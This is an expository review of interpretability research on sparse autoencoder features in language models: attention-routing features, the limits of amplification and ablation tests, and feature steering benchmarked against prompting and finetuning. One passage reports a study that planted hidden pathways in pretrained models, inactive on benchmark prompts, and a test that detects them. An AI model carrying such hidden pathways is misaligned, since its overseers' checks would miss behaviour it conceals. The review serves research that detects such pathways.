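Some features have an effect that no list of tokens could describe because they change which positions the model takes information from. In an attention block, each position produces a vector called a query and another called a key. The better a position's query matches its own key or an earlier position's key, the more information it takes from the position with that key. A block does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. For example, a feature active on a closing bracket might make the query there match the key at the corresponding opening bracket. The model's output would then depend on the information at the opening bracket.

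Liu and Deng looked for such features by projecting each decoder vector onto the query and key weights of the next layer instead of the vocabulary. For one head, with query weights $W_Q$, key weights $W_K$ and dimension $d$, the match between feature $i$ as a query and feature $j$ as a key is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q^{\top} \tilde{v}_i)\cdot(W_K^{\top} \tilde{v}_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\tilde{v}$ is a decoder vector after the attention block's own normalisation. A softmax over all the keys then turns the scores of each query into shares of its attention.

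They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 percent of its attention went to only ten other features. They called it a key hub if the ten features that attended to it most gave it more than a quarter of their attention on average. By these definitions, 54 percent of features in Gemma-2-9B were query specialists and 6 percent were key hubs, compared with 10 percent and 1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. As with the token lists, these percentages depend on the cut-offs. They also come from an artificial calculation that divides attention among all the features in the dictionary at once. In a real run only a few hundred features might be active, and the ten that a query specialist mainly attends to may not be among them.

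Liu and Deng therefore checked the effect on real passages. Removing a query specialist changed the attention of the relevant head by a median KL divergence of 0.01 to 0.25, depending on the layer, compared with less than 0.002 for controls. Removing a key hub changed later positions' attention to it by only about 0.001 on average, but this was more than the control in 88 to 98 percent of pairs. These controls, too, had vectors of similar length but not similar activations, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Liu and Deng didn't measure the effect on the model's output.

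Liu and Deng classified attention and tokens separately, so such features can also have coherent token lists. In Gemma and in the later layers of Llama, features with coherent lists tended to have weaker attention scores, though the two groups overlapped substantially. In the early layers of Llama, features that recognise input tokens could have stronger attention scores than the rest. This is plausible if one of their functions is to help later positions attend to those tokens.

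An incoherent token list is therefore not evidence that a feature is unimportant. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt gave arbitrary labels to pairs of random words, and the model had to find the pair that appeared in a new string and write its label. Removing nine features that were active throughout the task lowered the model's accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94 percent on average. Hardly any of the first nine had an effect that a fixed list could capture, because the correct label changed from prompt to prompt.

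### A likely blind spot in the input score

The results for Llama suggest that Arad and colleagues' input score would miss many early detectors in models with separate matrices. This is an inference, because they tested the score only on Gemma 2.

The input score depends on whether a feature's activating tokens appear in its writing-side list, which in early layers of Llama is almost never coherent. An early feature that is active only on "freezer" would therefore probably have an input score close to zero. Its output score would probably be low too, since the feature is unlikely to promote the unrelated tokens in that list. A clear detector would then look like the middle-layer features of Gemma 2, which scored low on both measures. Someone who applied the scores to Llama might conclude that its early layers have few input features, although Liu and Deng's reading-side lists suggest that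 most of its input features are there.

The problem should be easy to fix. One could compare the activating tokens with the encoder's projection onto the input embeddings, or compare the decoder vector with the input embeddings. Cho and colleagues used the second method, and all 2,872 Llama features they found with it were active at least once on the expected token. In Gemma 2, either change would probably make little difference, because its input and output embeddings are tied and most features' encoder and decoder vectors are similar.

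## Does a strong intervention show what a feature normally does?

If turning up a feature makes the model write "freezer", the feature's direction can produce the word. The model may still rely on something else when it writes "freezer" unaided. Amplification tests whether the direction can produce the word, and ablation tests whether the model relies on the feature. Running both tests on one feature can give four results:

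| Amplification makes "freezer" likely | Ablation makes "freezer" less likely | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature promotes the word, and the model relies on it in the contexts tested |
| Yes | No | The direction can produce the word, but the model doesn't need the feature to write it |
| No | Yes | The feature helps to produce the word only together with other features |
| No | No | The feature doesn't promote "freezer", or the tests were too weak to show it |

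Ablating a feature that promotes "freezer" may change nothing because other features also promote the word. Cho and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B. The feature may also be inactive wherever the model writes "freezer", in which case ablation removes nothing.

Ablating a feature can also change the output when amplifying it does nothing. In the Dallas example, suppose the "say Austin" feature becomes active only if its input exceeds 5, and the Texas and "say a capital" features each contribute 3. Turning on the Texas feature in a story about sailing wouldn't produce "Austin". But ablating either feature in the Dallas prompt would reduce the input to 3, and the model would no longer answer "Austin".

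*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) starts from Freiesleben's definition, under which part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Amplifying the part is one way to manipulate it, but Freiesleben's example involves removing it. In that example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it. Ronge and colleagues likewise call ablation the gold standard for measuring a feature's influence on the output.

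### Activations far above the natural range

Templeton and colleagues clamped features to five or ten times their observed maximum. To compute their output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the largest activation of any feature on the prompt, which can be an even larger increase, relative to its normal range, for a feature that is usually weak. For example, if the most active feature on the prompt has an activation of 100 and the tested feature never exceeds 20 in ordinary text, the test adds 1,000, which is 50 times the tested feature's natural maximum.

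A push of this size can overwhelm the rest of the residual stream. Suppose the stream vector has length 200 and the test adds a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to it. The total length becomes about 1,020, so the next normalisation shrinks everything the model computed from the text to about a fifth of its usual size. In the last layer, the output would depend almost entirely on the feature's logit weights. A high output score there may reflect little more than one token on the feature's list having a much larger weight than the rest of the vocabulary.

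A strong push in an earlier layer can make other components respond in ways they normally wouldn't. At ten times its natural strength, the Texas feature would contribute 30 to the input of "say Austin", far above the threshold of 5. The model might then write "Austin" in the sailing story. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the Texas feature produces "Austin" by itself, although at natural strengths it does so only when "say a capital" is also active.

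An intervention can even make the model produce the expected answer through a pathway it never uses on real text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem for activation patching, in which researchers copy part of the activations from one run into another. Suppose a stream has two dimensions. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would have a strong effect but is always zero on real text. Two texts produce the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference between them doesn't affect the output. If a researcher copies the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the second run into the first, the result is (0, −1). The output changes because the second dimension, which was zero in both runs, is now −1.

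Amplifying a single feature could have a similar result. Suppose two features are always active together at the same strength, and their directions have the values 0.2 and −0.2 in some dimension. These values cancel in ordinary text, but raising one activation from 1 to 10 while leaving the other at 1 gives a value of 1.8 in that dimension. This concern is realistic because Templeton and colleagues suspect that features are normally active together with several related ones.

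*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move activations away from values that occur naturally. This can be harmless, but in some of the paper's synthetic examples, the intervention activated a hidden pathway and still produced the behaviour the researcher's hypothesis predicted.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers knew exactly which interventions depended on the pathways. One method they studied, distributed alignment search, uses training to find a part of the activations that controls the answer. On a gender task, when the planted pathways were of a kind that shows up in individual units, they dominated 81 to 100 percent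 of the method's successes.

The paper also proposes detecting such cases by keeping later units within the range they show in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the effect disappears. This test separated genuine successes from false ones with a score of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, as long as the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range.

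Since the researchers planted the pathways themselves, this doesn't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. Sparse autoencoder features should also be less prone to the problem than trained directions, because the autoencoder's training ignores the output. But someone who amplifies thousands of features and keeps those with the largest effects is also selecting for the effect, however it is produced, so some of those features might work through unused pathways.

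### Discarding the reconstruction error

The steering procedure of Arad and colleagues also discards $e = h - \hat{h}$, the part of the stream vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If $\delta$ is the increase in the feature's activation, the new vector is

$$h' = \hat{h} + \delta v_i = h + \delta v_i - e.$$

The output score compares the result with the unmodified model, so it counts both the effect of adding $\delta v_i$ and the effect of removing $e$ as effects of the feature. Removing $e$ can matter by itself, as it did in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues.

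The reconstruction error $e$ matters more when the push is smaller. Suppose $e$ has length 30 and the feature direction has length 1. If researchers raise the activation by 1,000, the error hardly matters. If they raise it by only 20, removing the error changes the stream vector more than adding the feature does. Using a weaker push to avoid unnatural activations therefore makes the error a more serious problem.

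The error sometimes seems to make little difference. At a low strength, the "primary" and "hair" features of Arad and colleagues led to the same sentence, although the features come from different layers, whose autoencoders have different errors. If removing these errors had changed the sentence, the two results would probably have differed.

The simplest solution is to add the feature direction to the unchanged stream vector, $h' = h + \delta v_i$, as Templeton and colleagues in effect did. Another is to compare two reconstructions that differ only in the feature, as Hoang and colleagues did.

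### Feedback through generated text

Many studies judge the effect of amplifying a feature by counting words in the text that the model writes. These counts can overstate the effect, because each new token becomes part of the context for the next, and a word that has already appeared often becomes more likely to appear again. Suppose an amplified feature gives "hair" a probability of 0.05 at each position until the word appears, and the probability is 0.2 after that. In 20 tokens, the model would write "hair" about 2.1 times on average, compared with once if the probability stayed at 0.05, although the feature is no stronger.

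This problem affects generation success, which is a word count, but not the output score, which uses a single next-token distribution. Arad and colleagues limit the average to three list tokens per text, which excludes endless loops but not milder repetition.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of how much repetition depends on the way a model's tokens are chosen. Its repetition score is close to 0 if every word in a text is different and close to 1 if nearly all of them recur. With no features changed, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.18 on simple factual questions when it always wrote the most probable token. It scored 0.47 with beam search, which follows several possible continuations and keeps the most probable one. Amplifying a set of features chosen because they induce repetition gave about the same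 score, 0.48.

Steering can also affect later tokens without any repeated words, because later positions attend to the altered activations at earlier ones. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model needs steering at every token. They combined ten features into one direction for each of three aims: more fear, more sadness and less toxicity. They added each direction in the 16th layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, at some or all tokens. A controller steered more often when recent tokens had fallen behind the target. Steering about half of the tokens changed the text's emotion, as scored by a classifier, 89 to 92 percent as much as steering all of them.

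This seems to suggest that steering one token also affects the next few. Eshraghi and colleagues assume this in their mathematical model,

$$s_{t+1} = \phi\, s_t + (1-\phi)\,\beta_0 + g\,m_t + \eta_t,$$

where $s_t$ is how closely the activations at token $t$ match the target, $\beta_0$ is the usual level without steering, and $\eta_t$ is noise. The value of $m_t$ is 1 if the controller steers the token and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the effect of steering, and $\phi$ is the share of the match that carries over.

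But carry-over alone can't explain the result. If the controller steers a fraction $p$ of tokens, the average shift in this model settles at $gp/(1-\phi)$, so steering half the tokens gives half the shift of steering all of them. Eshraghi and colleagues attribute the efficiency to the choice of tokens, since steering has more effect at some tokens than at others. The classifier's score may also level off once a text is clearly sad. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from feedback through the text.

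Steering every token also made the text more repetitive, even though the researchers penalised repeated tokens. A measure of repeated three-token sequences rose from 0.01 to 0.12 when they steered Gemma towards fear, and to 0.09 when they steered it away from toxicity. Steering away from toxicity was meant to suppress a kind of language, so strong steering seems to cause some repetition whatever its target.

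To exclude feedback through the text, researchers can keep the text fixed and compare the next-token distributions at each position with and without the intervention. Cho and colleagues did this in their ablation experiments on ordinary web text.

### Features that induce repetition

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues both amplified and deactivated the same features, which researchers rarely do. To find layers that contribute to repetition, they measured how strongly each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack". They then amplified the features in these layers one at a time while the model answered questions, and called a feature a repetition feature if the answers had a repetition score of at least 0.4. The table shows the scores after they amplified or deactivated all the repetition features at once, or amplified an equal number of other features.

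| Model and layer | Type of question | No change | Other features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 9 | Lists | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT2-small, 9 | Simple facts | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | Lists | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | Simple facts | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
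| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | Lists | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | Simple facts | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Amplifying these features made the answers to both types of question much more repetitive. Deactivating them made a clear difference only for questions that ask for a list, where the answers were more repetitive to begin with. Yao and colleagues conclude that deactivation helps only if there is some repetition to remove. The amplification results alone could have suggested that the features were equally important for both types of question.

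The design also exaggerates the effect of amplification. A feature qualified as a repetition feature because amplifying it produced repetitive text, and the comparison features came from those that failed this test. Deactivation gives more independent evidence because it wasn't used to select the features. But the comparison doesn't include deactivating other features, so part of the decrease could come from disturbing the model in general.

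Yao and colleagues also changed the features in stages, starting with the most influential. In layer 9 of GPT2-small, amplifying the top tenth raised the repetition score on list questions from 0.37 to 0.55, about half of the full increase. Deactivating the same tenth lowered it only to 0.33, less than a quarter of the full decrease. So the features with the largest effect when amplified were probably not the main cause of the model's repetition without intervention, unless other features compensated when they were deactivated.

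The features that appeared in more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times and mathematics. Feedback through the text could explain this. For example, a feature that promotes a name may lead to repetition only because the model is more likely to write a name again once it has written it.

### Changes with strength, layer and context

Ronge and colleagues tested whether steering results like those on Claude 3 Sonnet hold up under different conditions. They used Llama 3.1 8B, with a 32,768-feature autoencoder for each of its 32 layers. They present selected examples rather than a quantitative test, and argue that even a few failures are a concern if people want to use steering for safety.

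In one successful case, a coffee feature in layer 18 made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with "coffee". Other features were less predictable:

- A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model name coffee at a steering coefficient of 5. At 6 it named tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to break down.
- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
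- A feature described as "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin. The answer was the same at 2, 5 and 10.

These results come from sampled text with a fixed random seed, which can make a simple effect look strange. Suppose the model gives baseball a probability of 0.60, soccer 0.25, tennis 0.05 and other sports 0.10. The sampler places these probabilities end to end in that order and picks the sport at a random point, which the seed fixes at 0.55. Without steering, this point falls on baseball. If a tennis feature multiplies the odds of tennis by four, the probabilities become 0.52 for baseball, 0.22 for soccer and 0.17 for tennis. The same point now falls on soccer, even though the feature has made soccer less likely. The feature's effect would be clear from the next-token distribution.

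Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers. It often caused chaotic text in early layers and had little influence in late ones. Arad and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results from features with high output scores, which are mostly in late layers. The results may differ because the two studies set steering strength differently. Arad and colleagues scale each push by the largest activation on the prompt, while Ronge and colleagues multiply the feature direction by the coefficient alone. In Ronge and colleagues' tests, coffee features had larger activations in deeper layers, so the same coefficient was probably a weaker push there.

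A feature can also have effects in contexts that its description doesn't cover. One feature in layer 29 is described as "references to coffee" but is active on the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues steered with it at a coefficient of −20 on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". An ablation only removes a feature, but a large negative coefficient pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, so it can suppress "coffin" even if the model wasn't relying on the feature.

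Unexpected effects of this kind were already known in 2024. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Durmus and colleagues, measured how steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet affected its results on tests of social bias and general knowledge. Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's knowledge. Ronge and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the features worked as intended in this range, since a feature with no effect would also do no harm.

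Some features also had large effects on topics outside their descriptions. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a feature about immigration.

Anthropic notes that the gender feature isn't necessarily active in text about age bias. Where it is inactive, ablating it would change nothing, so steering affects age bias there by turning on a feature that would normally be off. The researchers also steered the model while it read each question, which may have changed how it understood the question. They suggest that adding a direction could put the model in an "ungrammatical" internal state, and that multiplying the activations of features already active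 might work better.

Side effects may also depend on the model's training. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed them in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

### What controls and ablation can rule out

A careful experiment can answer some of these objections. For example, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered along a direction related to the language a model writes in, ablated the same direction, and repeated the steering with random directions of matched length. The ablation was

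$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is a reference vector. The stream's component along $d$ then has the same value as the reference vector's, while everything at right angles to $d$ stays the same.

Random directions test whether any push of the same length would have the same effect. If they make the text incoherent but don't change its language, general damage can't explain why pushing along the feature's direction does change it. Paulo and colleagues matched interventions by KL divergence, which prevents a feature from looking better only because the researcher pushed it harder.

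Neither control rules out a hidden pathway. A random direction in a stream of 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any particular direction, so a random push of length 100 would move the stream about 2 units along the pathway's direction. If the feature direction had a cosine of 0.3 with the pathway's direction, a push of the same length along the feature would move the stream 30 units along the pathway's direction. The feature could then activate the pathway while nearly every random control left it inactive.

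Ablation tests whether the model uses the feature at all. If removing the feature's natural activation makes "freezer" less likely, the model was relying on it in that context. But this doesn't show that strong amplification works the same way. Ablation can also be unnatural, since removing one of two features that are always active together creates a combination that never occurs in ordinary text.

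A negative result is harder to interpret, because ablating one feature could have little effect even if a group of related features were essential. Ronge and colleagues found five features related to coffee in layer 18 alone, and more than 150 across all layers. Researchers can remove related features together, or remove the entire component along a direction, as in the formula above. This tests the group more strongly but is a weaker test of any one feature, because several features can contribute to the same component.

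A more direct way to link amplification to normal function would be to take fixed text where a feature is normally active and raise the feature's activation gradually from zero to beyond its natural range. Researchers would keep the reconstruction error and record the next-token distribution at each level. If "freezer" became steadily more likely throughout the natural range, stronger amplification would probably be exaggerating a normal effect. If the distribution didn't change until the activation reached ten times its natural maximum, the experiment would show what the direction can make the model do, but not what the feature does in ordinary text.

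## Do sparse autoencoder features steer output better than other directions?

A feature can change a model's output without being the best way to change it. A researcher who wants a model to write about freezers could amplify a freezer feature. They could also add the average difference between the model's activations on text about freezers and on other text, retrain the model slightly, or just ask it to mention freezers. Comparing these methods helps researchers choose between them, and it also bears on whether generation features are the parts from which a model builds its output. If they are, one might expect them to steer the output better than directions found in other ways.

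Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in a large comparison, *AxBench*, that autoencoder features did worse than several simple alternatives. Later papers dispute how much of this was due to the features themselves and how much to the way Wu and colleagues chose them.

### How AxBench scores steering

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", in its answers to unrelated instructions. Wu and colleagues took short descriptions of the concepts from Neuronpedia's lists for Gemma Scope autoencoders, so every concept has a feature that supposedly represents it. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

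GPT-4o mini gives each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score $c$ measures how well the answer incorporates the concept, the instruction score $i$ how closely it relates to the instruction, and the fluency score $f$ how well it reads. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero.

Two examples from *Steering LLMs?* show the effect of this rule. With a feature for alcohol amplified, Gemma-2-9B correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a feature for China amplified, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. This answer also got 2 for concept, but 0 for instruction, so its overall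 score was 0. A feature that makes the model ignore the instruction therefore scores 0, however clearly it promotes its concept.

The score under this rule depends heavily on steering strength, because a push that is too weak leaves out the concept and one that is too strong ruins the answer. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to calculate the final score.

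### The simple baselines

The main rivals to autoencoder features were these:

- Prompting: GPT-4o mini writes a prompt telling the model to include the concept in its answers, even where it seems out of place.
- Finetuning: the researchers train the model on example answers that contain the concept. One version, LoRA, adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights. Another, LoReFT, trains a small edit to its activations.
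- Difference in means: the researchers subtract the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and add the resulting direction to the stream.
- ReFT-r1: a method of Wu and colleagues' own, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make answers containing it more probable.
- Linear probe: a direction trained only to distinguish tokens in examples with the concept from tokens in examples without it.

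GPT-4o mini also wrote the example answers that contain the concept. The training set for each concept had 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. The table gives the average overall scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
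| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

An answer scores at least 1 overall if it gets at least 1 on all three grades, and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.140 therefore means that at most 14 percent of answers contained the concept, related to the instruction and read acceptably all at once. With prompting on the larger model, at least 53 percent of answers must have done so, because the maximum score is 2.

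Prompting has an advantage that has little to do with directions, because the developers trained these models to follow instructions. The difference in means is a fairer comparison because, like an autoencoder feature, it is a single direction that the researchers add to the stream. It takes no training beyond computing two averages. It steered better than the autoencoder feature at every layer, though only narrowly at layer 31 of the larger model.

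The method of intervention affected the average score about as much as the choice between these two directions. Wu and colleagues normally added a multiple of the feature direction to the stream. When they clamped the feature's activation instead, the average over the four settings fell from 0.165 to 0.088. This drop of 0.077 was slightly larger than the 0.074 gap between the feature direction and the difference in means, which averaged 0.239.

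### A test of the label as well as the feature

The comparison gives the supervised methods another advantage because it relies on Neuronpedia's feature labels, which can be wrong. Suppose Neuronpedia labels a feature "references to freezers", but amplifying it makes the model write about electricity bills. The autoencoder then fails the test of steering towards freezers. The wrong label doesn't affect the difference in means, which the researchers compute from examples written to match the label. The supervised methods also learn the concept from text by GPT-4o mini, which later judges the output.

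Mistakes of this kind are probably common. Most Neuronpedia labels are based on text that activates the feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such descriptions predicted a feature's effect less well than descriptions based on its output. Wu and colleagues accept that label quality explains at least part of the poor result, and add that the labels are often skewed towards particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

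They tried to correct for this by using the training examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the averages over all four settings.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (overall score) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
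| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, best detector | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder, labelled feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Choosing a better detector greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was also among the best detectors but steered poorly. We would expect this if detecting a concept and promoting it are different tasks. In the earlier two-dimensional example, (1, −0.75) was the best vector for detecting a freezer without false alarms from kitchens. Adding that vector to the stream would also push the model away from kitchens, which probably wouldn't help it write about freezers.

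AxBench shows that features chosen by their labels, or by how well they detect a concept, steer badly on average. It leaves open how well features chosen for their effect on the output would steer.

### Choosing features by their output score

Arad and colleagues addressed this question using their output score, which is the probability of the most likely token on a feature's own list when that feature is strongly amplified. They tested the features from both layers of Gemma-2-9B and dropped those whose output scores were too low. The table gives the average AxBench score of the remaining features.

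| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement compares the bottom row with the top one, and a large part of that difference was there before the filter removed any features. At layer 20, the rerun alone multiplied the score by 1.5 and the filter by a further 1.9. At layer 31, the rerun multiplied it by 2.8 and the filter by only 1.2. About three quarters of the total increase at layer 31 therefore came from the rerun rather than from choosing features by their effect.

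Arad and colleagues acknowledge the higher starting point and suggest that it comes from a different sample of instructions or from the instability of a language model as a judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and sampled the model's text at a lower temperature, which makes improbable words rarer. They also averaged each of the three grades over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean for each answer.

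The order of averaging can make a big difference. Suppose a feature produces two fluent answers. One is entirely about the concept but doesn't follow the instruction, so it gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency. The other follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, so it gets 0, 2 and 2. Scored separately, both get 0. If we average the grades first, we get 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first never lowers the score, and here it gives the feature a good score even though neither answer both followed the instruction and included the concept.

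Arad and colleagues used a new judge and a new order of averaging for their own scores, but compared them with the figures that Wu and colleagues had published for prompting, finetuning and the other methods. If these changes raised the scores of unfiltered features by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8, they would probably have raised some of the other methods' scores too.

Each concept in this test has one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the average. Suppose that 100 of 500 concepts pass the strictest threshold at layer 20 and average 0.546. The other 400 must then average about 0.23, and the average over all 500 is still 0.293, because the filter doesn't improve any feature. Someone who wanted one of the 400 missing concepts would still need another feature, whereas the published scores for prompting and the difference in means cover the full list.

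Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained. At layer 20, the score fell from 0.373 to 0.338 when the threshold increased from 0.001 to 0.01, then rose to 0.546 at the strictest threshold. This irregular pattern could mean that few features passed the strictest threshold, which seems likely because layer 20 is near the middle of the 42-layer model, where output scores tend to be low. The remaining concepts may also be easier for every method, because a feature needs a single highly probable token to get a high output score.

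Even taken at face value, the filtered scores are below those of the strongest methods. At layer 31, the filtered features scored 0.470, above ReFT-r1's 0.401 but below LoRA's 0.580. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues claim 90.7 percent of the best method's performance. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA (0.546 against 0.602), but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, which makes the share 86.7 percent. LoReFT scored 0.777 and prompting 1.075. These scores at best support the abstract of the preprint, which calls the filtered features "competitive with supervised methods", and not the abstract of the version published in November 2025, which describes them as "matching" existing supervised methods.

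Every row in the rerun uses the same judge and order of averaging, and scores mostly rise with the threshold. A quick measurement of one token's probability therefore helps predict whether a feature will steer whole answers, even though those answers have to follow an instruction.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) proposes selecting features by how much amplifying them changes the next-token distribution. Unlike the output score, this criterion doesn't penalise a feature whose effect falls on tokens outside its list. Selecting features this way improved steering by 52.52 percent over the output score on three language models.

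The same paper compared how interpretable autoencoders are with how well they steer output, and found a rank correlation of 0.298. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the paper selected features with a large effect on the output, the correlation disappeared. So a feature that is easy to describe is not much more likely to be useful for steering, and may be no more likely among features with strong effects.

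### Features labelled with Stack Exchange tags

*Steering LLMs?*, published by Jørgensen and Hansen in May 2026, claims in its full title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. To find better labels for features, they ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and matched features to the tags that users had given the posts.

For each feature, they recorded the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag wherever this share exceeded a threshold. They scored the match between a feature and a tag with a version of the F1 score,

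$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ is the number where it wrongly predicts the tag, and $FN$ is the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight $w$ corrects for how common the tag is. With the paper's settings, $w$ is about 10 for a tag that applies to one post in a hundred.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and that a feature is active in 80 of them and in 5 posts without the tag. The ordinary score, with $w$ equal to 1, is 160/185, or 0.86. With $w$ equal to 10, the score is 160/230, or 0.70. The 5 false alarms then count for more than the 20 missed posts, so the method favours features that are active almost only in posts with the right tag.

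Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped tags with few posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. For every pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They used cross-validation, with some of the instructions used to choose the strength and the rest to score it, and repeated this with different splits.

In several forums, the features at layers 17 and 32 scored about the same as LoRA did in AxBench (around 0.6), but lower than prompting. This is much better than AxBench's original result for autoencoders. The order of averaging can't explain the improvement, because the overall score is again a harmonic mean for each answer.

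But simpler concepts may explain some of the improvement. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen think may be because a tag like "baseball" is easier for the model to understand than a typical Neuronpedia description. They reran prompting on the new concepts but took the scores for LoRA and most other methods from AxBench, so LoRA might also have done better on a concept like baseball. Still, the gap between features and prompting on the concept grade was smaller than it was with the Neuronpedia labels, so better labels probably contributed too.

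Jørgensen and Hansen also write that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but AxBench reports that they chose the strength separately for each concept. The two studies therefore differ little on this point, except that Jørgensen and Hansen used more instructions.

Removing the output score, the part of the selection procedure that depends on a feature's effect on the output, lowered the results only modestly. Features chosen without it still steered better than random ones, even when the researchers tested both groups with their original Neuronpedia labels. Most of the improvement came from choosing features by the text that activates them, which seems to contradict Arad and colleagues' view that activating text is of little use for predicting how well a feature steers.

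The two results may be compatible, because Jørgensen and Hansen looked at activity over whole posts, whereas the "primary" feature of Arad and colleagues is most active on one word. A feature that is active on much of every baseball post is also active just before words about baseball, as a generation feature would be. If this conjecture is right, it would explain why steering works well with topic features and badly with detectors for single words.

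The evidence comes from one model. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B with another set of autoencoders, they couldn't steer that model well. They also found answers where the judge seems to have missed the concept. A "training" feature made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and a "spain" feature made it write in Spanish. The judge gave both answers 0 for concept, although the features evidently had effects related to their labels.

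### Adding a feature's neighbours

All these comparisons use one feature at a time for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) combines many features into a single direction. Existing methods for combining features run the model on desirable and undesirable texts, rank the features by how differently they behave on the two, and keep the top $k$. One ranks them by the difference in average activation, and others by how often they are active or how much information they carry about the model's behaviour.

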